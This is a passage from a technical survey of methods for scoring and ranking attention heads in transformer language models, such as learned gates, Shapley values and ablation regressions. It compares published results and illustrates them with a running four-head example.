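Suppose three heads have totals of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise, and K is 2. With τ = 1, the gates are 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. With τ = 0.1, they are almost exactly 1, 1 and 0. The gates add up to 2 in both cases. Li and colleagues start training at a high temperature, where every head's gate is partly open and the slopes are useful, and lower it until each gate is nearly 0 or 1.

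With 12 of BERT's heads kept, the selected set stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, and further training only improved the model's weights. Without the falling temperature, the selection never settled. This result shows stability only within one training run, and a run with a different seed could still settle on different heads.

In the four-head example, K = 1 would keep A or B, K = 2 would add C, K = 3 would keep A, B and C, and K = 4 would add D. The penalty gives the same ranking, with the same arbitrary choice between A and B.

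The method works with frozen weights or with weights that train alongside the gates. Joint training did better at almost every number of remaining heads. With it, BERT lost 5.5% accuracy on a language-inference task with 12 of 144 heads left, and a translation model lost 4.22 BLEU with 4 of 72 heads left. This is a good reason to prefer joint training for pruning, but the heads chosen with frozen weights are a better guide to how the original model works, because a frozen model can't compensate by learning something new.

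### Helpful, harmful and irrelevant heads

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for studying a model rather than pruning it. The method freezes the weights and fits one number between 0 and 1 for each head, with no random gates. Fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

If a head has no effect on a task, the loss doesn't push its gate either way, so its final value mostly depends on where it started. A gate near 1 could then belong to a head that the model needs or to one that does nothing. To tell them apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates several times:

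1. Fit the gates to minimise the loss alone.
2. Starting from that result, fit them again with a small reward for open gates. Call the values G⁺.
3. Starting from the same result, fit them again with a small reward for closed gates. Call the values G⁻.

The reward is small enough that the loss determines the gates of heads that matter, so the reward should determine only the gates of irrelevant heads.

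| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | High | High | G⁻ |
| Harmful | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.1 scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 for each of the other roles. In the four-head example, C is helpful and D is harmful. A and B both stay open when the fit rewards open gates, but only one of them does when it rewards closed gates. One fit would therefore label A helpful and B irrelevant, and another might do the reverse.

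Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on grammar, common-sense and mathematics tasks. In a model gated by G⁺, they switched individual heads on and off and compared performance. Removing helpful heads lowered the probability of the right text, removing irrelevant heads did little, and removing harmful heads raised it. This supports the scores only for the gated model in which they were fitted. The same head could have a different effect in the intact model, where the harmful heads are still active.

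More heads were helpful for mathematics than for the other tasks. On average, 52.6% of heads scored at least 0.5 for helpfulness on mathematics, compared with 25.6% on grammar and 27.4% on common sense. These proportions were very similar across the four models.

The individual labels were much less stable. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds, then counted the heads that scored at least 0.5 in every fit and the heads that did so in at least one. The table gives the range over the four models.

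| Task | Helpful in all ten fits | Helpful in at least one | Harmful in all ten fits | Harmful in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Overall, 84% of heads were helpful or harmful in at least one fit. Redundancy would produce this pattern. In the four-head example, ten fits would almost certainly label A and B helpful at least once each, but only C would be labeled helpful every time. Nam and colleagues similarly argue that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for a task.

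Redundancy between identical heads can't explain all of this. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were helpful to grammar in at least one fit and 57.2% were harmful in at least one. These sum to 129.3%, so at least 29% of the heads were helpful in one fit and harmful in another. A head may help alongside some heads and interfere with others, as Nam and colleagues suggest. Or some irrelevant gates may have drifted low in the first fit without the small reward reopening them, which would make those heads look harmful. The seed counts can't separate these explanations, but under either one, a single fit is a poor basis for calling a particular head harmful.

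Nam and colleagues recommend fitting the gates several times. To compare their scores with activation patching, they gave each head its highest helpfulness score over 10 or 20 fits, so that a head counted if it belonged to any sufficient set. The heads found by patching had significantly higher scores than the rest.

They also used gates to separate two abilities that normally work together. In their contrastive version, a single set of gates had to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another. The experiment covered six simple word tasks, such as giving a word's plural. One kind of prompt taught the task with ten examples, and the other described it in words and gave a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

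On the plurals task, gates fitted to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% on example prompts and from 98% to 0% on instruction prompts. Gates fitted to do the opposite lowered accuracy to 0% on example prompts, but also to 21% on the instruction prompts they were meant to preserve. Across the six tasks, performance was largely maintained on example prompts in four when the gates were meant to preserve it, and on instruction prompts in three. The two abilities evidently use partly different heads, but some of the heads also seem to be needed for the task itself.

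### Straight-through gates

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, used the biased but simple straight-through method on frozen models. Each head has a trainable number a, and its gate is 1 if sigmoid(a) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model runs with these hard gates, while the backward pass uses the slope of the sigmoid. Their objective is

max(0, gated loss − intact loss − log r) + λ × Σ sigmoid(a)

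where r is the largest allowed ratio between the perplexity of the gated model and that of the intact one. They set r to 1, which makes log r zero. Whenever the gated model is at least as good as the intact one, the first term is zero and only the penalty acts, so more gates close until the loss exceeds the limit.

An open gate's slope is computed with the head fully in place, so the method starts with the same weakness as the gate-gradient score. In the four-head example, the slopes for A and B are both zero while both gates are open, so the penalty pushes both to close. If both close in the same step, performance drops below the limit and the slopes push both to reopen. Training can correct this mistake, unlike a gradient score computed once, but the gates may keep switching. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 8 texts and kept the set of gates with the lowest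 loss relative to the intact model on its batch, a choice that depends partly on luck because the batches are so small.

They fitted gates on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and separately on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. As a baseline, they averaged the results from five random choices of the same number of heads.

| Model | Heads in the intact model | Kept, fitted on WikiText | Kept, fitted on LAMBADA | WikiText perplexity, intact → gated | WikiText perplexity, random heads |
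|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 471 | 642 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 628 | 775 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 650 | 780 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |

The selected heads worked far better than random ones, and the gated models slightly outperformed the intact ones on new WikiText passages without retraining. Removing the other heads also made the models much less likely to reproduce text from their training data. GPT-2-XL reproduced 315 of 5,590 memorised 16-token continuations after the WikiText pruning.

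The perplexities are good evidence that the kept heads are sufficient for this kind of text. They are weaker evidence that each closed head is unimportant, because some may duplicate heads that stayed open. The study doesn't measure how much the selected set changes between seeds, but it does find that the choice of text matters. In every model, the gates fitted on LAMBADA kept 130 to 171 more heads than those fitted on WikiText, and the two sets of heads were different.

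## Shapley values and other averages over sets of heads

When two heads can do the same job, a leave-one-out score gives both zero, and learned gates usually keep one and close the other. The Shapley value divides the credit evenly between them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its players. Researchers apply it to a model by treating each head as a player and the model's performance as the earnings.

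### Definition and rules

Remove every head from the model, then add the heads back one at a time in some order, recording how much performance changes as each head arrives. A head's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

Shapley value of head i = average over orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of heads that arrive before head i, and v(S) is the model's performance with only the heads in S, minus its performance with no heads.

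The four heads in the example can be added in 24 orders. A comes before B in 12 of them and adds 4 points. In the other 12 it comes after B and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 2. B's is also 2, for the same reason. C always adds 2 and D always subtracts 1.

| Head | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 5 |

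The Shapley values add up to the full model's score of 5, while the leave-one-out effects leave 4 points unexplained. This is one of four rules that a fair division should follow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe them all:

- The values add up to the performance of the whole group.
- A head that never changes performance, whatever set it joins, gets 0.
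- Two heads that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, a head's value is the sum of its values on each.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. However, although it divides credit fairly, a low value doesn't mean a head is safe to delete. After D, heads A, B and C tie for the lowest value, but deleting A loses no points and deleting C loses 2. Recomputing the values after each deletion would help, as it does for gradient scores.

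### When leave-one-out effects and Shapley values agree

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also set out to prove that leave-one-out effects are not Shapley values. A head arrives last in one out of every n orders, where n is the number of heads, and its contribution there is its leave-one-out effect. Therefore

Shapley value = leave-one-out effect / n + contributions from the other orders

They conclude that a head's Shapley value and its leave-one-out effect cannot be equal outside a degenerate case. But the equation shows only that a Shapley value usually differs from one nth of the leave-one-out effect. C and D each have the same score in both columns of the table, as does any head that makes the same difference to every set.

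Their paper contains another such case. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much can flow from each token towards the output. They prove that these flows are Shapley values for tokens in the same layer when performance is measured as total flow. The proof relies on each token adding the same amount to whichever set it joins, so removing one token at a time would give the same numbers. It remains true that leave-one-out effects are not *generally* Shapley values, since the two differ when heads overlap or depend on each other, as with A and B.

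### The link to gradients

In the smooth version of the example, the slopes for A and B are zero at a gate value of 1, but they average 2 when all four gates rise together from 0 to 1. The average slopes for C and D are 2 and −1. These four averages are the Shapley values.

To see why, read t as the probability that a head is present. The smooth formula then gives the model's average performance over random sets of heads, and the slope for A is the average effect of adding A to such a set. Now suppose each head arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. The arrival times put the heads in a random order, and if A arrives at time t, each other head is already present with probability t. Averaging the slope over t therefore gives the same result as averaging A's effect over all orders.

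The match is exact only because the formula treats gates as probabilities. In a trained model, a gate at 0.5 halves the head's output on every input, rather than keeping the whole head half of the time. Averaging slopes while all the gates rise is related to the Shapley value and takes far fewer runs of the model, but the two methods can give different scores when later layers respond nonlinearly to a weakened signal.

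### Estimating the values by sampling orders

An exact calculation needs the performance of every possible set of heads. A model with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ of them, so researchers sample:

1. Draw a random order of the heads.
2. Start from the intact model and remove the heads one at a time in that order, measuring performance after each removal.
3. Credit each head with the drop in performance when it was removed.
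4. Repeat with new orders and average each head's credits.

Each order of 144 heads requires 144 evaluations and gives one measurement per head. The measurements can be noisy. A's credit is always 0 or 4, so its average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.2, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, save compute by no longer removing heads in each order once fewer than half remain. This also focuses the estimate on models that still mostly work, but it changes what the score measures. If A and B were two of 144 heads, B would already be gone in only about a quarter of the measurements of A. Those measurements would average about 1, which is between A's leave-one-out effect of 0 and its Shapley value of 2.

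They also stop measuring a head once it is probably not harmful. A statistical result called the empirical Bernstein bound limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

margin = σ√(2 log(3/δ) / t) + 3R log(3/δ) / t

Here t is the number of measurements, σ is their standard deviation, R is their range, and δ is the allowed chance of error. Held and Yang set R to 1 and δ to 0.1. For a head with 1,000 measurements and a standard deviation of 0.02, or 2 points of accuracy, the margin is about 1.2 points. If the head's average is +1.5 points, the true value is probably positive and sampling stops. If the average is −1.5 points, the upper limit is negative and they remove the head.

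This works well for finding harmful heads but less well for ranking the useful ones, because it stops measuring a head once the head is clearly useful, which leaves its value imprecise.

### Harmful heads in a multilingual model

Held and Yang studied interference, the tendency of a fixed-size model to get worse at every language as it learns more languages. They suspected that some heads specialise in patterns from particular languages and add noise in others.

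They trained XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English data for two tasks. In language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In tagging, it labels each word's part of speech. They tested inference in 15 languages and tagging in 13, measuring performance as accuracy on 512 examples per language. They then removed every head whose value was reliably negative, without retraining, and measured accuracy on separate test data.

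For language inference, each language had between 4 and 9 negative heads. Removing them raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese and was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. For tagging, only 6 of the 13 languages had any negative heads. Accuracy in those six rose by 3.4 points on average, but most of that came from Chinese, which gained 12.4 points after losing 18 heads. The other five gained 1.6 points on average.

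As baselines, Held and Yang removed the same number of heads, chosen either at random or by the gate-gradient score of Michel and colleagues. The table's averages for these two baselines are calculated from the accuracies Held and Yang report for each language.

| Heads chosen by | Language inference, average change | Tagging in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +1.6 points | 50.2% → 62.6% |
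| Gate-gradient score | +0.4 points | 50.2% → 48.9% |
| Random choice | −3.5 points | 50.2% → 55.3% |

Removing random heads also improved Chinese tagging significantly, so some of the largest gain came from having fewer heads of any kind.

The gradient baseline is also at a disadvantage because it uses the absolute value of the slope, while the Shapley value is signed. The baseline therefore protects a harmful head like D. The comparison can't show how much of the Shapley value's advantage comes from the sign and how much from averaging over sets. A signed leave-one-out score would have separated the two effects with only 144 evaluations per language.

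Rankings from different languages agreed closely, except for Swahili. The fifth head in layer six had a positive value in Swahili and a strongly negative one in the other 14 languages. Held and Yang noticed in a single example that this head connected the endings of related Swahili verbs. Swahili also had the least text in the model's original training data, which might explain the difference equally well.

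Because the rankings agreed across languages, the heads that were harmful in English could be used in place of those from other languages. On language inference, removing these heads for all languages worked about as well as choosing heads separately for each language. On tagging, no heads had negative values in English, so this method removed none.

Held and Yang also pruned heads from the model step by step, and accuracy on language inference stayed above the intact model's for the first six removals. With 44% of the heads left, the Shapley ranking was 12.2 points better than the gradient ranking. It was also 15.1 points better than Shapley values estimated without the two shortcuts, probably because plain sampling was noisier and counted removals from models that had already failed. Averaged over all pruning levels, the advantage over the gradient ranking was only 0.6 points. The gradient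 ranking was better once more than 80% of the heads had been removed, but by then neither model did much better than guessing.

The Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient scores, or several days on one graphics card.

### Fitting a regression to random sets

A cheaper relative of the Shapley value ablates many random sets of heads and fits a linear regression to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed it for the components of neural networks in general. Applied to heads, it has three steps:

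1. Choose a fraction p of the heads at random, ablate them all together and record the model's performance.
2. Repeat this for many random sets, usually called masks.
3. Fit the equation: performance ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if head i was in place and 0 if it was ablated, and the weight wᵢ is the head's score. Each run provides information about every head, whereas a leave-one-out run provides information about only one.

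With enough random sets, a head's weight equals its average effect when a fraction p of the other heads are missing. In the four-head example, A adds 4 points if B is missing and nothing otherwise, so its weight is 4p.

| Fraction of heads ablated | Weight of A (and of B) | Weight of C | Weight of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | −1 |
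| Almost all | 4 | 2 | −1 |

The top-ranked head depends on the fraction. C ranks first at 5%, and A and B rank first at 75%. The top row is the leave-one-out effect, and averaging the weights over all fractions from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

### Finding a few important heads with few runs

An ordinary regression needs at least as many measurements as unknown weights, so it would take more than 1,000 masks for a model with 1,024 heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used between 100 and 400. They assumed that only a few heads matter for a given task and that the effects of those heads roughly add up. Under these assumptions, Lasso, a regression that penalizes the size of the weights, can set most weights to zero and find the few that matter. The number of masks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the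 number of heads.

They ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured accuracy on only 100 questions for tasks such as mathematics. In their preferred version, every head is ablated in about the same number of masks. They compared it with a leave-one-out ranking and with a sweep that removes the worst head, tests all the others again and repeats until five are gone. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model with 1,024 heads lost when they removed each method's top five heads.

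| Task | Leave-one-out (1,024 evaluations) | Repeated sweep (5,120) | Regression (100 or 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

Removing the heads chosen by the repeated sweep hurt performance the most on every task. This is expected if some heads can stand in for others, since the sweep can find a head's substitute after removing that head. The regression did about as well as leave-one-out on maths and code with a small fraction of the evaluations. These may be favourable runs, though. Averaged over three random seeds, removing the regression's top five heads lowered accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B by 40.6 points on maths and 18.3 on rhyming.

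The regression is better at finding the main heads than at ranking the rest. With 300 masks on the maths task, it found on average 67% of the top two heads by leave-one-out score but only 27% of the top ten. Bair and colleagues explain this difference by noting that only two heads matter much for this task. Removing those two lowered accuracy by 35 points, and the lower-ranked heads have effects too small to rank reliably.

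ProxySPEX, an earlier method, also estimates interactions between heads, so it can in principle represent that head A matters only when head B is missing. Bair and colleagues ran it on 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the top five heads it found after 500 evaluations did about as much damage as ablating the top five their own method found after 300 evaluations covering the whole model. They had too little compute to give ProxySPEX its original budget of 5,000 evaluations, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions are unimportant.

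### How many heads to ablate at once

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, adapted the method of Bair and colleagues to Qwen3-4B and ablated about 5% of its 1,152 heads in each mask. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, ablated 75% of heads.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
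|---|---|---|
| Heads ablated in each mask | About 5% | 75% |
| Number of masks | 200 | 10,000 for each image |
| What the ablation replaces | The head's whole output, with zeros | What the head reads from the image, with an average over other images |
| Metric | Accuracy on 100 questions | Logit of the right answer |

Kim and colleagues asked ten vision-language models to name the main object in an image. Ablating single heads revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the images, no head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. On held-out masks, the regression explained between 77% and 92% of the logit's variance on average, depending on the model.

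They then tested the ranking by restoring heads from the top down until a fully ablated model recovered 80% of its logit, and by removing heads from the top down until the intact model fell to 20%. In both tests, the regression needed fewer heads than single-head ablation, attention weights or random choice. When they varied the fraction between 12.5% and 87.5%, fractions above 50% gave the best rankings.

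The four-head example has the same pattern. Suppose the goal is to bring the model from 5 points down to 1. Following the ranking at 75% means removing two heads, A and B. Following the ranking at 5% means removing three, first C, then A, then B.

Ablating a low fraction of the heads also makes it hard to detect pairs like A and B. With 200 masks that each ablate 5% of the heads, a given pair is ablated together in only 0.5 masks on average, so about 60% of pairs are never ablated together. With 10,000 masks that each ablate 75%, every pair is ablated together in more than 5,000.

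Removing a high fraction of heads causes another problem when the replacement value is zero and the metric is accuracy. Bair and colleagues found two second-layer heads in Llama-3.1-8B that each lowered accuracy on maths by about 81 points when removed alone. If each mask removed 75% of heads, only 6% of masks would leave both in place, and nearly all the others would produce a model that fails regardless of which other heads are removed. If each mask removed 5%, 90% of masks would leave both in place. Kim and colleagues could remove a larger fraction because they blocked only information from the image, so the heads could still process the text normally.

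The right fraction of heads to remove therefore depends on the question. Removing a small fraction estimates roughly what leave-one-out measures, with fewer runs. Removing a large fraction is better for finding groups of heads that can replace each other, if the model can still function without most of its heads.

Chen and colleagues caution that 200 measurements are few for 1,152 weights, that many of the lower weights are zero or close to it, and that ties can decide which heads they select. They wanted to choose which stored attention data one copy of the model should pass to another, so they added up the weights within each group of heads that share such data. When the receiving copy could also see the question, keeping the top 50 of 288 groups gave 87.6% accuracy on maths problems, against 60.5% for random groups. With only 10 groups, the ranking did no better than random choice.

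### Objections to averaging over sets

The most obvious objection to these methods is how much compute they need. For Llama-3.1-70B, a single random order takes 5,120 evaluations, as many as scoring every head by leave-one-out, and a usable estimate may need hundreds of orders. Regression takes fewer runs if few heads matter, but Kim and colleagues still needed 0.81 hours on a graphics card per image, or about 160 hours for 200 images.

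Another objection is that most sets of heads make a model that nobody would use. A Shapley value gives as much weight to a head's effect in a model with 10% of its heads as in one with 90%. Suppose a 144-head model works normally until any 30 heads are removed, then fails completely. In every order of removal, the 30th head removed is assigned the entire drop in performance. Every head is equally likely to be the 30th, so all 144 get the same value, and the values don't show what any of them does.

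Trained models can behave somewhat like this. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, found that selectively removing heads from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse rapidly. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads their method identified for a task, performance was quite poor. Stopping each order halfway, as Held and Yang did, avoids the most heavily damaged models, but the values no longer have to add up to the whole.

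The choice of replacement value matters as much for Shapley values as it does when replacing a single head. In the earlier two-head model, if the heads vary independently, their Shapley values are 10.54 and 2.75 with zero replacement but 0.04 and 1 with mean replacement, so the ranking still flips. The four rules determine a unique division only after a researcher has fixed the replacement value, the data and the metric.

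### A pairwise approximation

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, avoids running the model on sets of heads. For each head, he records which token gets the most attention at each position, over 500 maths problems. A group's earnings are the entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary from one problem to another, so task performance plays no part in the score. He keeps only the terms for single heads and for pairs in the same layer:

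score of head i = Hᵢ + ½ Σⱼ I(i, j)

Hᵢ is the entropy of head i's records, and I(i, j) is the mutual information between heads i and j, which measures how much knowing one head's records reduces uncertainty about the other's.

In TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 704 heads, the highest scores were in layers 8 to 16 of 22. Bouchaffra did not remove any of TinyLlama's heads, so his results don't confirm that the model depends on the high-scoring ones. In GPT-2, removing the 20% of heads with the lowest scores raised perplexity on the maths problems from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. When he removed 12% or fewer, random removal sometimes did better.

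The formula also appears to have a sign error. In the paper, the terms for single heads and pairs must add up to the entropy of the group. For two heads, that entropy is Hᵢ + Hⱼ − I(i, j), so the pair's term should be negative. Suppose two heads always attend to the same tokens and each has an entropy of 2. Their joint entropy is also 2, so each head's Shapley value is 1, but the paper's formula gives each head 3. The formula therefore gives a head a higher score for duplicating others, which is the opposite of what a Shapley value does with A and B.

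The mutual information may not be reliable either. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer scored about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 examples can produce. Bouchaffra interprets these scores as high redundancy, but any two heads would reach the maximum if each had a different record for every example, even if the heads had nothing in common. The advantage over random pruning in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence for the method, which the study did not compare with a gradient score or with leave-one-out effects.

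## How scores change with task, data and metric

The same scoring method can score and rank attention heads differently if the task, its wording, the number of examples or the performance metric changes. Adding examples reduces random error, but it doesn't make a ranking for one task valid for another.

### Different tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained BERT on five tasks at once. Three tasks use pairs of sentences: judging whether one follows from the other (inference), whether two questions mean the same (paraphrase), and whether a sentence answers a question (answering). The other two are classifying news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment. They computed each head's gate-gradient score for each task, removed the 30% of heads with the highest scores for one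 task, and measured accuracy on all five.

| Heads removed | Inference | Paraphrase | Answering | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.91 | 87.64 | 90.26 | 94.50 | 92.05 |
| Random 30% | 80.68 | 85.42 | 85.05 | 93.65 | 91.23 |
| Top 30% for inference | 58.23 | 71.52 | 61.39 | 91.99 | 85.32 |
| Top 30% for paraphrase | 62.54 | 69.43 | 60.80 | 91.54 | 85.13 |
| Top 30% for answering | 59.29 | 70.96 | 57.50 | 91.88 | 86.35 |
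| Top 30% for topic | 65.88 | 76.28 | 69.35 | 80.01 | 85.09 |
| Top 30% for sentiment | 69.50 | 77.40 | 73.96 | 86.51 | 82.45 |

Each task lost the most accuracy when its own top heads were missing. To measure this, the study defines a dissociation score, in which relative accuracy is the pruned model's accuracy divided by the intact model's:

dissociation = average relative accuracy without other tasks' heads − relative accuracy without the task's own heads

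For answering, this is 73.5% − 63.7% = 9.8 points. (The paper lists 11.07 for answering and 9.84 for topic, but its accuracies give these two values the other way round.)

The rankings also have a lot in common. On inference, removing the heads chosen for sentiment lowered the score by 14.4 points, compared with 25.7 for the heads chosen for inference and 3.2 for random heads. The sentiment heads therefore accounted for more than half as large a drop as the inference heads, even though the two tasks are very different.

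The researchers also trained models on two tasks at a time. In BERT, the dissociation score was positive for all ten pairs of tasks, and for four pairs it was above 10%, their threshold for clear specialisation. Pairs of more similar tasks had lower scores. The separation came partly from training, since most scores were small when they froze BERT's layers and trained only the output layers. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the average by 6.32 points. A ranking computed before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

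Rankings can also differ between training runs on the same task. Liu and Chen (2023), in *Picking the Underused Heads*, found that gate-gradient rankings in the summarisation model BART-large changed with the random seed and the learning rate, so they averaged the scores over several runs.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used ablation to find the heads that matter when a model reproduces memorised text. Examples from the same domain shared most of their top 20% of heads, and this overlap was greater in larger models. Overlap between domains was lower and shrank as models grew. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, about 1.4% of heads were important in every domain.

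*CASS* (2026) also found little overlap between tasks in the top 20% of heads, except for moderate overlap between coding and mathematics. But the low overlap is partly a result of its score, which subtracts a head's average contribution over all tasks from its contribution on one task. This removes generally useful heads from every list. Suppose one head contributes 10 on each of four tasks, and another contributes 3 on coding and 1 on each of the other three. By raw contribution, the first head leads on every task. Once the averages are subtracted, the first head scores 0 on every task and the second leads on coding with 1.5.

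### From English text to other kinds of data

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested whether a head's behaviour on English text predicts its importance on data that isn't language. The study used 192 heads in six middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and took two measurements of each head:

- The text-copying score is how strongly the head attends to tokens that match the current word, over 95 English sentences.
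- The ablation damage is how much the error rises when the head's output is set to zero. For this, Bektursun froze the six layers and trained a small input and output layer around them on four tasks with strings of bits, such as copying a string or adding two binary numbers.

Five heads ranked first or second for damage on at least one task, and four of them were among the 38 heads with the highest text-copying scores. The paper's main figure for the probability of this happening by chance is 0.0013, but this excludes the fifth head, which ranked 114th for text copying. Including that head raises the probability to 0.006. A stricter test, which allows for other cut-offs and attention patterns the study could have used, gives 0.013.

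The text-copying score did not predict damage within a single layer. Bektursun trained a simulated robot arm to move cubes using only layer 26, then zeroed each of that layer's 32 heads in turn. Removing the head with the strongest evidence from the earlier tests lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, the fourth-largest drop. But across all 32 heads, removing those with higher text-copying scores tended to do less damage (the Spearman correlation between score and damage was −0.37).

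Text-copying scores can correlate positively with ablation damage across all heads but negatively within each layer. Suppose three heads in one layer have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and ablating them does damage of 3, 2 and 1, while three heads in another layer have scores of 4, 5 and 6 and damage of 6, 5 and 4. The correlation is −1 within each layer and 0.54 over all six heads. The score identifies the layer with the more important heads but ranks the heads within each layer in reverse order of importance.

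This is only one possible explanation, because Bektursun's two tests also used different tasks, and the six-layer test checked only the five most damaging heads. The robot result also varied between training runs. Over five runs, removing the chosen head did 1.82 times as much damage on average as removing a control head from the same layer. The ratio ranged from 1.17 to 3.20, and the run described above had the highest.

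Retraining can also change which heads matter. In another test, removing all four heads that scored highly on both measures raised the error on a recall task only from 0.05 to 0.07. Bektursun suggests that retrained versions of the model do the task with different heads.

### Different text for the same task

In an early test of whether rankings carry over to new text, Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head removals on a second test set for each model. BERT's second set contained sentence pairs from sources outside the training data, and the translation model's contained noisy internet text instead of news. For both models, the correlation between the heads' effects on the two sets was above 0.5. Michel and colleagues concluded that the most important heads are "universally" important, but described this as a first step because their test sets were small.

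A correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the scores agree with themselves. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses the same split-half correlation r that Huang computed for the copying items, where it was 0.974. The paper treats effects as reliable if r is at least 0.6 and as impossible to interpret if it is below 0.3. It then corrects the correlation between two measurements for their noise:

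corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

If the reliability r were 0.6 for both of Michel and colleagues' test sets, correcting for it would raise a raw correlation of 0.5 to 0.83, so the two rankings would agree closely apart from noise. Michel and colleagues did not report reliability, so the true agreement could be well above 0.5.

The correction is approximate, as the paper acknowledges, because r measures the reliability of scores computed on half the examples, while the raw correlation uses all of them. A standard adjustment estimates the reliability of the full set as 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.75 when r is 0.6. The corrected correlation would then be 0.67.

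Wording can affect scores more than the source of the text does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, scored the connections between components, rather than whole heads, separately for each of 1,000 prompts. When GPT-2 small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, the prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. The most important connections overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

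If heads' effects differ between templates, averaging scores over templates can give a ranking that is wrong for every prompt. Suppose head P has an effect of 2 on one template and 0 on another, head Q has the reverse, and head R has an effect of 1.2 on both. With equal numbers of prompts from each template, the averages are 1, 1 and 1.2. R ranks first, although it is not the most important head on any prompt.

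Paraphrasing did much less harm in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025). Méloux and colleagues compared circuits, again made of connections, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Circuits found on paraphrased prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.799, which means that two circuits of the same size would share about 89% of their connections. But Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found the two groups. They also averaged scores over whole datasets before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

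### The number of examples

Scores also vary from one example to the next. Méloux and colleagues patched individual connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The number of examples needed to rank heads depends on how much their effects vary between examples. If the standard deviation of a head's effect equals its mean, the average over 100 examples has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Suppose two such heads have true effects that differ by 10% and their errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is about 14%, so 100 examples can't reliably put the heads in the right order. The gap reaches two standard errors at about 800 examples, or about 200 if the standard deviation is half the mean. Far fewer examples are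 enough to separate a head with a large effect from one with almost none.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on different versions of the data to measure how much this variation changes the final selection. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The last column is calculated from the Jaccard index, assuming the circuits are the same size.

| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Share of connections in common |
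|---|---|---|
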